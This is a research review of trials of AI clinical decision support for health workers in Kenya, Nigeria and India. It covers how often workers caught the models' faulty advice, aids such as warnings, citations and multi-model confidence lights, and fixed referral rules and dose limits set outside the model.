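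An earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had linked a nearly identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and tested whether its tool improved patients' outcomes. Research staff phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided which cases counted as treatment failures. Failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

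Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant.

The group with the tool had slightly more treatment failures, but lower odds of failure after adjustment for the clinic and the officer. The uneven spread of the two groups across the clinics may explain the difference. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, while at another they saw 90 of 675. If failures were more common at the clinics where these officers saw most of their patients, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant,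 but that figure is the reduction in the adjusted odds, not in the number of failures.

The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, treatment plan and the completeness of the note. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* headlines this kind of result. But the Kano trial is a reason for caution, because there too, readers thought better of the notes than physicians who had seen the patients did. In Nairobi, the software also let officers copy the model's wording into the record, so a note could improve without the officer doing anything differently. The Nairobi trial found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients, used malaria drugs, or diagnosed and treated high blood pressure.

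### What officers did after a red alert

The panel examined 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with a red alert. For each, they rated the advice, recorded how far the officer had followed it, and judged whether that decision was justified. The counts below come from the flow diagram in the trial report.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
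|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| All | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The last two ratings cover 42 outputs, or 4.2%. Officers ignored 17 of these, followed 16 in part and followed 9 completely. They therefore ignored 40% of the bad advice, although with only 42 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 56%. They also ignored 22% of the advice the panel considered safe.

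How well the officers told safe advice from unsafe advice depends on how the "partly followed" cases are counted. If following any part counts as accepting the advice, their d′ was about 0.5. If only following all of it counts, their d′ was about zero, because they fully followed 21% of the unsafe advice and 20% of the safe advice. The trial report does not specify which parts they followed, so an officer who partly followed unsafe advice may have caught the error and used only the sound part, or missed it and used the harmful part.

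#### Mostly under-reliance

The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified, but the flow diagram shows that officers were not accepting bad advice in large numbers. Of the 716 unjustified decisions, 487 were to follow the advice only in part, 214 were to ignore it, and 15 were to follow it completely. So in 98% of these decisions, the officer left out some or all of what the model recommended, and most of what the model recommended was safe.

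The panel seems to have judged officers' decisions largely by the quality of the advice. It approved 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice completely, and 180 of the outputs that officers followed completely were safe. It approved 18 of the 232 decisions to ignore the advice, and 17 of the ignored outputs were unsafe. The diagram doesn't link individual cases, so this match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the panel applied a strict standard, under which an officer who acted on most of a sound recommendation could still count as wrong.

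The officers may have had good reasons that the panel couldn't see. An alert is based on what is in the record, so it may call for an examination that the officer has done but not yet recorded. A patient may refuse a test or be unable to pay for it. Advice can also be safe but not worth the time. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who used the tool, told NPR that she found its recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest were seldom wrong. Her team may see five or six patients an hour.

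Even so, officers entirely ignored 206 safe outputs, which is a large number for alerts that were supposed to be critical. They ignored about 12 safe outputs for every unsafe one. By the arithmetic from the example of 1,000 consultations, ignoring advice at those rates does more good than harm only if following an unsafe output is at least 12 times as harmful as losing a safe one. That might be true if the unsafe output is a dangerous prescription and the safe one points out a missing line in the notes. It is much less likely when the safe alert concerns a serious illness that the officer has overlooked.

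#### Harmful advice in an earlier version

Besides under-relying on the model, officers in these clinics sometimes followed its harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when officers had to press a button to get the model's comments. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of these records. Judging by the final notes, officers fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115, partly adopted it in 42, and did not act on it in 48.

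The officers rejected 42% of the harmful advice, almost the same share as in the later trial, but made no changes in 62% of visits. Harmful advice thus seems to have been more likely to enter the notes than the model's advice in general, though the two figures measure slightly different things. This may be partly because the most common harmful recommendation was an unsuitable medicine, which takes seconds to add to a plan, whereas much of the useful advice would have required further questions or an examination. If so, the officers were favouring advice that was easy to act on, which would lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance on the model.

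#### What a green light hides

The audit covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how often the tool displayed a green light when the officer had made a serious mistake, or whether officers then stopped looking for mistakes. Njeri's description suggests that some officers find a green light reassuring. She told NPR that the tool lets her know when "you're on the right track", and compared it to a superior who says that you are doing okay. That is a fair way to read a green light if the model rarely misses anything, but the model has only the information that the officer has recorded.

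### Is imperfect checking still better than unaided care?

Health workers make many mistakes without a model, so a tool whose errors they often miss could still leave patients better off. Njeri told NPR that one four-month-old boy "would have just gone home" without an alert. She had taken his fever and stuffy nose for a cold, but then got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

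Kano should have been a good place for such a tool to help, since the physicians found errors in 64% of the plans that CHEWs wrote alone. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because it includes minor faults, such as not advising a patient to rest, and because the physicians had test results and other information that the CHEWs lacked. The CHEWs also said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so many of the faulty plans would never have been used. But the physicians thought that 52% of the plans could cause short-term harm and 9% could raise the risk of permanent harm or death.

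The model's comments hardly improved the plans. If the share of faulty plans fell at all, it probably fell by no more than about four percentage points. The trial therefore doesn't support the claim that care with imperfect checking is better than unaided care, though it gives little reason to fear that such care is much worse. A lack of medical knowledge in language models can't fully explain the result. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* found that models outscored Kenyan clinicians on written cases, as they had in Rwanda. But in Kano, community health extension workers wrote the notes the model worked from and decided which of its suggestions to use.

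The results of the Nairobi trial are more encouraging. Researchers compared patient outcomes between officers who had the tool and officers who did not. Their best estimate is that the tool led to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to one more. A small benefit is therefore more likely than harm, but the trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, not an improvement of this size. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

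The earlier review of Kenyan records supports the same conclusion. The model's comments led officers to remove or reduce a risk in 118 of the 1,469 records, while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. A clinic might accept that trade-off if the risks removed and the harms added were equally serious, but the comparison does not account for severity. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

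Rare, serious harms are harder to assess. In the trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool died or were hospitalized, compared with 17 in the group without it. The independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most such events or nearly doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference does not show that care with the tool is equally safe. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, and Penda Health already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, which a rural government clinic might not do.

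Both trials compared a worker with the model to a worker without it. Neither included a group that followed the model's advice automatically, so neither directly measured what the worker's judgement added. The Kano table allows a rough estimate. If every suggestion counts equally, CHEWs who followed all of them would have made 0.66 more changes per patient towards the physician's plan than away from it. The CHEWs in the trial, who chose which suggestions to follow, made only 0.30 more. Most of the difference comes from sound suggestions about history and examination, such as asking another question or repeating a measurement, which the CHEWs usually skipped.

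The CHEWs' judgement helped with prescriptions and tests. Following every suggestion about these would have moved the plans slightly further from the physician's, by 0.06 changes per patient, while the CHEWs' own choices moved them closer by the same amount. This net gain of about one change for every 16 patients is probably too small for a physician comparing the two notes to notice.

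## Training, warnings and citations meant to improve checking

The researchers in Kano had warned the CHEWs that the model's comments could be wrong, yet the CHEWs followed good and bad suggestions at nearly the same rate. A warning can only encourage workers to be more careful, which can help those who already know the right answer. Workers who don't know it need the missing fact, or at least some sign that the particular answer is doubtful.

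Sánchez cites research in which gaps in knowledge contributed to wrong diagnoses about as much as biased thinking did, and efforts to correct only the biases gave inconsistent results. Most tests of aids for checking AI advice have involved doctors, medical students or volunteers in online experiments, so the aids' value to community health workers is largely inferred.

### Warnings that the model can be wrong

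The simplest aid is a warning under every answer. Kıyak and colleagues tested the standard wording in a randomised trial with medical students. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) gives that wording as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that such warnings did not meaningfully change the students' diagnoses. The students already gave ChatGPT's feedback less weight than people usually give to advice, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that another caution has little effect on people who are already sceptical. A warning might have more effect on ASHAs, who accepted more than half of a chatbot's wrong replies.

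Vicente and Matute (2026) had better results with a much easier task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. In the first of three experiments, 175 university students imagined they were clinicians and sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI made suggestions, and its errors always went in the same direction. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure. Students told the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions than those told the accuracy rate, although the two figures are equivalent. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. In the third, people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it, even when they were warned.

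Anyone could see which colour predominated, so participants needed no further knowledge to reject a wrong suggestion. An ASHA also has the knowledge she needs when a chatbot contradicts a danger sign she has learned. But if it gives the dose of an unfamiliar drug, she cannot tell whether the dose is right, and a warning might make her doubt right and wrong doses equally. Vicente and Matute mention a similar risk in earlier studies, where people who saw an AI fail at the start followed it less but could become too reluctant to use it.

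### A traffic light based on three other models

A general warning is the same for every answer, so workers can't use it to decide which one to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a signal that changed from case to case. In this randomised trial in Lahore, 72 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

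The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and, below it, a percentage and a coloured light for the specific case. The percentage and light came from the average rating given by three models from different families. According to Syfrah (2026), which republishes the trial's registration, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it reached that level but not 100%, and green only at 100%.

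Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is encouraging evidence that on-screen signals can reduce the harm from faulty advice, though the true gain could be very small. The result is not reported separately for cases with planted errors and cases with sound advice. If it is an average over all six cases and the doctors gained nothing on the sound ones, they gained about 15 points on the faulty ones. But part of the gain may have come from the sound cases, because a green light could have persuaded some doctors to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected.

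The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from the effect of the accuracy figure, because the same doctors saw both. All of them had at least 10 hours of training in using language models. In the earlier Lahore trial, doctors with 20 hours of training still scored 14 points lower when some of the advice was faulty, so the light may help in a way that such training does not.

#### When the checking models make the same mistake

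Planted errors are an easy test for this type of light. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's text themselves, so the checking models were not particularly likely to share them. A model's own errors may be harder to detect, because different models are trained on much of the same material and can make mistakes about the same patient.

Missing facts cause the same problem. If the worker with the feverish ten-month-old doesn't mention that the girl is refusing to drink, the three other models will check the chatbot's advice against the same incomplete message. All three may then approve keeping her at home, which would turn the light green.

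The benefit of using several checking models depends heavily on how often they miss the same errors. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 consultations, and each of three checking models misses a fifth of the errors. If the models miss errors independently, all three will miss the same error only 0.8% of the time, so a wrong answer will pass all three checks about once in 2,500 consultations. If they always miss the same errors, ten of the 50 wrong answers will pass, or one in 100 consultations. Real models probably fall between these extremes, and a trial with planted errors cannot show where.

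Workers may also misunderstand what a colour refers to. Trip Database (2026) describes a clinician who asked its AskTrip tool about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. The answer described the treatment as investigational, but a green box beside it said "Good". The clinician and a medical student at first took the green as support for the treatment, when it showed confidence in the answer. This is one anecdote, but the same mistake could be dangerous on a home visit, where an ASHA might take a green light next to advice about a sick child to mean that the child was well.

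### Citations that seem to support the answer

Many medical chatbots cite sources so that users can check whether the source supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 doctors who treated skin conditions, 43 of whom had finished specialist training. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the choice made by CORA, a tool that searches guidelines and a textbook before a language model answers, and the passages CORA had cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

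The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The table covers the cases in which either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| Doctor's view of the citations | CORA right, doctor wrong at first: changed to the right answer | CORA wrong, doctor right at first: kept the right answer |
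|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed to support CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When the doctors disagreed with CORA, they mostly gave up their own answer if a citation seemed to support CORA's, whether CORA was right or wrong, and mostly kept their own if no citation did. For these disagreements, d′ is about 0.3 with apparent support and 1.0 without it, so the doctors seem to have been worse at telling right advice from wrong when they thought a source backed it.

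Trusting the citations was still sensible on average. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. In the first row of the table, the doctors gained 93 right answers and lost 15, which a health programme might accept. However, the remaining errors were harder to catch, because a passage on the right disease or drug could look like proof of a wrong answer.

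The figures for wrong advice come from only 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The experiment also does not show that the citations caused the gap. The doctors judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and a doctor who already doubted her own answer may have been more willing to see support for CORA's. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the quality of the citations and had no group that saw answers without them.

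#### What a worker does with a source she can't judge

The doctors had advantages that an ASHA would not have. They knew the subject, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences for them. The researchers also used only the questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, which were less than half of the original set.

An ASHA given an extract from a dermatology textbook would probably have to judge it by the book's title or publisher. Chanda and colleagues hid the sources' names so that doctors would judge the text rather than the institution, but ordinary chatbots show those names. The ASHAs in Rajasthan rejected nearly all the wrong advice given in the health department's name, but that advice contradicted their training, and a wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug would not contradict it.

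A reference to the right row of the worker's own dose card would be more useful, because she could immediately compare the model's dose with the one on the card. The figure shown for that row would have to come from the card itself, since a model could cite the right row and still misstate the dose. Even an accurate citation would not show her that a necessary question had not been asked.

### Explanations and confident wording

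Liu and colleagues report that people defer to AI more as its advice becomes harder to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier or made it seem more worthwhile than trusting the AI. Vicente and Matute describe the wider evidence as mixed and cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

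*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study outside medicine, compared tutors with members of the public on AI-assisted decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and showed only its verdict, tutors erred 66% of the time and the public about 76%. Adding written reasoning increased over-reliance on the AI, while highlighting the relevant words had no notable effect. With written reasoning alone, tutors were no longer significantly better than the public at resisting wrong advice, though this does not prove that the two groups were equal. Fluent reasons may therefore be a poor aid even for people who know the subject.

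The chatbot could also express doubt. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), GPT-4o and two Llama models answered exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and included a phrase saying how sure they were. When they used strong wording, GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time on average, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin, and Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a local computer, was wrong 49% of the time. Both Llama models were about as accurate when they sounded unsure as when they sounded certain, so their wording was almost no help in judging their answers.

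In a separate test, people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese saw the beginning of an AI's reply to a difficult geography question and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time. That much reliance is reasonable if such replies are right 85% of the time, but risky if only half are right. Participants were more willing to rely on uncertain wording in Japanese than on its English equivalent, perhaps because tentative phrases are more common in ordinary Japanese.

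Rathi and colleagues used trivia, which is a poor substitute for medical advice, and did not test Hindi, Hausa, Kinyarwanda or Swahili. Their results still suggest that a programme shouldn't just translate "I'm not sure, but" and assume that workers will take it as a reason to check. Removing words such as "definitely" may not help either, because people tend to rely even more on plain statements, such as "Give 1,000 mg", than on emphatic ones.

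### Practice with errors, and deciding before seeing the advice

Medical training alone does not make people good at recognising a model's errors. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, asked final-year students to judge ten answers by GPT-3.5, five of them wrong, and to name the earlier training that had helped. The students' accuracy at identifying the errors was 56%, according to *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, and random guessing would have given about 50%.

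*Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which doctors in specialist training compared a language model's answers about an invented patient and learned a method for appraising them. After the workshop, the share who felt confident appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share concerned about inaccurate output rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. The surveys were anonymous, with 53 replies before the workshop and 44 after, and did not test whether the doctors had become better at finding errors.

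No published trial appears to have trained nurses or community health workers on a model's known errors and then compared them with untrained colleagues. Such a course could show an ASHA ten replies about feverish children, some of which omit any question about drinking, and tell her after each one what she had missed. She would learn how the model fails and practise the danger signs. A trial of the course would need to include many sound replies in the final test, to show whether workers had merely learned to distrust the chatbot. It would also need to test them on replies from a newer model, whose errors might differ from those they had practised on.

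#### Deciding first

Health workers who decide before seeing the advice can still be misled by it. The dermatology doctors always answered first, yet when CORA was wrong they gave up 17 of their 48 right answers. The CHEWs in Kano also wrote a plan first, with little apparent benefit.

In *Bridging the experience gap*, Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked junior anaesthetists to make their own decision in simulated cases before consulting an AI. The comparison group of juniors worked alone, so the study can test the whole procedure but not whether deciding first helps. Testing that would require a comparison group that saw the same advice straight away.

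The order may matter less for an ASHA if she has no diagnosis to record. She could still first record a simpler decision, such as whether to refer the girl today, and the findings behind it. If the chatbot then disagreed, she would at least know there was something to resolve.

#### Delays and written reasons

Other aids make it harder to accept advice without thinking. *Show me the evidence* (2026) calls this cognitive forcing and distinguishes it from aids that inform people about the AI's reliability. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that such measures have reduced over-reliance, but notes that most research on the problem has used multiple-choice decisions. It is harder to make someone notice a question missing from a long reply.

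The extra time can also be used to encourage reliance on the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), researchers wanted to reduce under-reliance, so they made users wait 15 seconds after seeing the AI's advice and showed them reasons supporting it during the wait. A clinic that added a pause to catch errors would therefore need to consider what the worker reads during it.

Programmes can also require workers to explain their decisions in writing. Sánchez describes an opinion article by Sokol recommending that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Covering both choices matters because requiring a reason only for rejection makes accepting the advice quicker. The CHEWs in Kano, who had to describe any error they reported, reported almost none.

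### Does regular use weaken the skill that checking needs?

All these aids work better if the worker can still judge a patient without the model. The main evidence that regular AI use may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to point out such growths. The researchers compared only procedures done without the AI. The doctors found at least one such growth in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the AI's introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

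The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It may reflect a loss of skill, or the doctors may just have been paying less attention. The researchers also did not assign procedures at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Sánchez's search found no other study that directly tested for loss of skill among doctors. Even if the decline is real, it has to be weighed against the benefit of using the AI. In a separate randomised trial, a similar tool raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

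Workers can also learn a model's mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had used a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after it was gone, although they could easily have done the task correctly. In their 2026 experiments, people worked through 60 pictures with the AI and then 25 without it, and warnings reduced this carry-over. A new ASHA whose chatbot rarely asks about drinking might come to think the question is unimportant. But a chatbot that always asked it might teach her the habit, and the experiments don't suggest that people learn only an AI's mistakes.

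New workers may be at greater risk than the Polish doctors, who had already developed their skill. People who use AI from their first day may never develop it, though there is little direct evidence on this. Sánchez proposes that health services evaluate audits of how well clinicians perform without AI. For an ASHA, such an audit could be a few cases on paper, where she says what she would ask and whom she would refer.

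### Which aids suit which workers

Doctors and clinical officers often know enough to correct a wrong answer once something makes them look again, so aids that prompt more care or flag a particular answer suit them best. CHEWs may benefit from the same aids when they treat common illnesses, but for less familiar ones they would need an aid that supplies a dose or a guideline. A programme would have to choose aids for nurses based on what each nurse does and knows.

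ASHAs mostly need the missing fact, in a form they can check with the patient. The table uses this reasoning to match each aid to cadres. These matches are inferences, because none of the trials above tested an aid on ASHAs, CHEWs or clinical officers.

| Aid | What it adds | Where it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | A reason to take more care | Doctors and clinical officers; ASHAs when the advice contradicts something they have learned | Workers ignore it, or also distrust good advice |
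| Light from other models | A sign that one answer is doubtful | Doctors and clinical officers; ASHAs who can reach someone for help | The other models make the same mistake |
| Extract from a medical source | Evidence to weigh | Doctors; clinical officers and CHEWs for familiar illnesses | The source covers the right topic but does not support the answer |
| Row of the worker's own card | The dose or danger sign | All cadres, especially ASHAs | The card does not cover the problem |
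| Deciding first | A judgement to compare with the advice | Doctors, clinical officers and CHEWs; ASHAs for referral decisions | The first decision is wrong, or the worker abandons a right one |
| Practice with faulty replies | Knowledge of how the model fails | All cadres, if the practice covers their own tasks | A new model fails in different ways |

A programme could combine several of these measures, but each takes some of the worker's time. A busy clinical officer may stop reading warnings long before she stops looking up doses. A sensible first trial for ASHAs would compare the same chatbot with and without the relevant row of the worker's card beside each answer. The trial should include drugs that the card does not cover, to see whether workers who find no row look for help or accept the chatbot's dose.

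## Mandatory referral triggers and dose limits set outside the model

Warnings, coloured lights and citations all leave the worker to judge whether the model is right. A programme can also take some decisions away from the model. Ordinary software can use rules that clinicians wrote in advance to decide whether a child must go to hospital and how many tablets to give, so a mistake in the model's text cannot change either decision. These rules already exist, and many community health workers carry them on paper. But a referral rule helps only if the worker checks for danger signs and the family can get to the hospital.

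### What happens to the feverish girl

With a referral trigger in place, the worker caring for the ten-month-old with fever and fast breathing must enter the girl's age and answer a fixed list of questions before typing her own. The list includes whether the girl can drink, so the worker doesn't have to remember to ask. If the worker isn't sure, the software displays an instruction to offer the breast or a cup and watch.

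The questions can come from WHO's *Caring for the sick child in the community* (2020), a chart booklet for community health workers who see children aged two months up to five years. The 2020 edition reprints a 2014 text, in a version for places where HIV or tuberculosis is common. The table groups the danger signs by how a worker would find them.

| How the worker finds the sign | Danger signs |
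|---|---|
| Asking the caregiver | Cough for 14 days or more; diarrhoea for 14 days or more; fever for the last 7 days or more; blood in the stool; convulsions; vomiting everything; HIV together with any other illness |
| Asking, then offering a drink | Not able to drink or feed anything |
| Looking at the child | Chest indrawing (the lower chest pulls in as the child breathes in); unusually sleepy or unconscious; swelling of both feet |
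| Measuring the upper arm with a coloured strap, from six months of age | Red on the strap; yellow on the strap if the child has HIV |

One sign is enough for urgent referral. The software compares the worker's answers with this list, finds that the girl cannot drink, and shows a clinician's prewritten message that she must go to a health facility now. It shows no generated text about whether she could stay at home. Blocking all such text is safer than trying to filter out reassuring sentences, because advice to give small sips and watch the child can look like ordinary good care.

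The booklet then tells the worker to explain why the child needs to go, give the first dose of treatment, write a referral note, arrange transport and help with other difficulties. In a training story in WHO and UNICEF's *Caring for Sick Child in the Community* (2014), a worker also advises a mother to keep giving breast milk on the way and to cover her son only lightly. A language model could still help, for instance by translating the explanation into the mother's language or drafting the note from the recorded answers, as long as it can't cancel the referral.

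If the girl had been drinking normally and had no other danger sign, the worker would have followed the booklet and treated her at home. She would have received an antibiotic for five days, a malaria test if she lived in a malaria area, and a follow-up visit after three days. The software would have opened a box for free questions only at this point.

### Doses from a table, and questions the tool refuses

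The booklet also gives the doses. A child between two months and three years old who has a fever and cannot drink gets one 100 mg suppository of artesunate, a malaria drug, before leaving. A child under 12 months with fast breathing gets one 250 mg tablet of the antibiotic amoxicillin as a first dose. The software can look up both doses from the girl's age.

Turning such a page into software reveals gaps that a trained person might fill without noticing. The booklet tells the worker to start rehydration solution "if child can drink", but it does not repeat that condition for the antibiotic tablet, and this girl can't drink. Someone has to decide what instruction the screen should show for the tablet. The doses are given as numbers of tablets and suppositories, so they are right only for the strengths the booklet names. A clinic that received 500 mg amoxicillin tablets would double the dose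 unless somebody changed the table.

Paracetamol isn't in the booklet's dose table, so a tool that used only this table would have to withhold the dose unless the programme added the row from the worker's own card. The dose limit must also cover any text the model generates. Otherwise the worker could read 100 mg in the table and 1,000 mg in the paragraph below it. To prevent this, the software could hold back any generated reply that contained a dose.

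An instruction to the model is a weaker safeguard than a filter on its output, because models don't always follow instructions, whereas a filter that looks for a number followed by "mg" works the same way every time. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe instructing GPT-4-Turbo to avoid specific prescriptions and dosages in a WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women in India.

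The booklet tells the worker to refer a child with any condition she cannot manage, so the tool should do the same instead of replying that it cannot help. A three-week-old baby, for example, is too young for any row in the booklet. Software that used the nearest row could give a dangerous dose, so the tool should send a sick newborn to a health facility. The George Institute's *Building AI Solutions Based on Essential Needs, Not Just Hype (Part 2)* describes a chatbot for ASHAs that was meant to answer only from Indian guidelines, but limiting a model's sources doesn't determine when a patient must go to hospital. In the project's first field test, ASHAs used voice messages and rarely typed, so a fixed list of questions would probably have to be spoken aloud too.

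### A rule for pregnancy

The urgency of a symptom can depend on how far along the pregnancy is, or on whether the woman has given birth. Jha and colleagues' rules treat severe headache or vision changes as a crisis during pregnancy, but as a reason for same-day care after the birth. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that treat reduced fetal movement as an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first. The software therefore needs information about the stage of pregnancy before it can apply the rule.

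The wording of a rule can determine whether a patient is referred. The table in Jha and colleagues' paper lists "Severe headache / vision changes", while the text describes a severe headache *with* visual changes. The pregnant woman in Rajasthan with a severe headache would be sent to hospital if either symptom is enough, but missed if both are required, because nobody has asked about her eyesight.

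### Tests of language models with fixed rules

Jagga and colleagues tested fixed rules at Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical messages a month from Indian families. A language model helps the nurses spot emergencies. The original system gave the model a simple list of danger signs and let it decide. In the new system, the model only picks out symptoms and details such as the baby's age, and separate software applies 231 rules written by clinicians. The researchers also tried putting the rules in the model's prompt and letting it decide.

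All three systems used Gemini-2.5-Flash on the same 427 real messages, 147 of which clinicians had classed as emergencies. The counts below are calculated from the paper's scores for recall (the share of emergencies caught) and F1 (which also takes false alarms into account).

| System | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms (of 280 other messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides, with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
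| Model decides, with the clinicians' rules in its prompt | 123 | 87 |
| Separate software applies the rules | 119 | 73 |

The rules made a large difference, but moving them out of the model into separate software did not measurably improve accuracy. The difference between the last two systems could easily be due to chance. The separate software did let clinicians see whether a mistake came from the translation, the model's reading of the message or a missing rule. They have since added 48 rules without changing the prompt.

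The new system still missed 28 of 147 emergencies, or 19%. It can apply a rule only to symptoms that the family mentions and the model picks out, and many of the messages are short, informal and in more than one language. The two clinicians who labelled the messages also disagreed at times about what counts as an emergency, giving the same label only 83% of the time. After the launch, Noora Health saw no increase in missed emergencies across 152,421 messages, but this measure relies on nurses to notice and report what the system missed.

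Jha and colleagues' chatbot goes further by preventing the model from answering high-risk messages. When its rules, or a second check that looks for similar descriptions, flag a message as high-risk, the woman receives a text written by experts. In a test with 150 labelled cases, this step caught 86.7% of emergencies. The model can still advise urgent care for messages that aren't flagged, but it can't lower the urgency of those that are.

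Neither test involved community health workers, and both systems had to find symptoms in free text. Fixed questions would avoid that problem.

### How many sick children reach hospital

Suppose community health workers see 1,000 sick children, of whom 30 are severely ill. The workers recognise a danger sign in 80% of the 30, or 24 children, and wrongly record one in 5% of the other 970, or about 48. A mandatory trigger refers all 72. If 60% of the families complete the journey, about 14 of the 30 severely ill children reach hospital, even though the trigger worked every time a worker recorded a sign.

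These inputs are invented, but field studies provide a rough check on each of them.

#### How common danger signs are

In Malawi, *Feasibility, acceptability and impact of integrating malaria rapid diagnostic tests* reports that community health workers found danger signs in 268 of 19,732 children with a new fever (1.4%). In *Management of children with danger signs in integrated community case management care*, Matte, Ntaro and colleagues (2023) report that Ugandan workers recorded them in 229 of 18,430 visits (1.2%). The rate was higher in a study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, *Testing a simplified tool and training package*, where 37 of 152 children (24%) had a danger sign. Those children may have been sicker, but the lower rates elsewhere could also reflect workers rarely looking for danger signs. The assumed 3% lies between these figures.

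#### How often workers recognise the signs and refer

The Congolese study compared community health workers in ordinary practice with others who had a simplified tool and extra training. The first group checked for all the relevant danger signs in 26% of children and correctly referred 7 of the 14 who had one. The group with the tool and training checked for all the signs in 63% of children and correctly referred 20 of the 23 who had one. The numbers are small and the researchers did not assign workers at random, but the improvement is encouraging.

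Results elsewhere are mostly worse than the assumed 80%. In *Integrated Community Case Management of Childhood Illness in Ethiopia*, Miller, Amouzou and colleagues (2014) report that data collectors re-examined children whom health extension workers had just seen, and found that only 34% of those with severe illness had received correct care. Correct care may involve more than referral, so this is probably a stricter measure. *Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria*, a review, found three studies of how often workers correctly referred severe cases, with rates from 29.4% to 70.0%.

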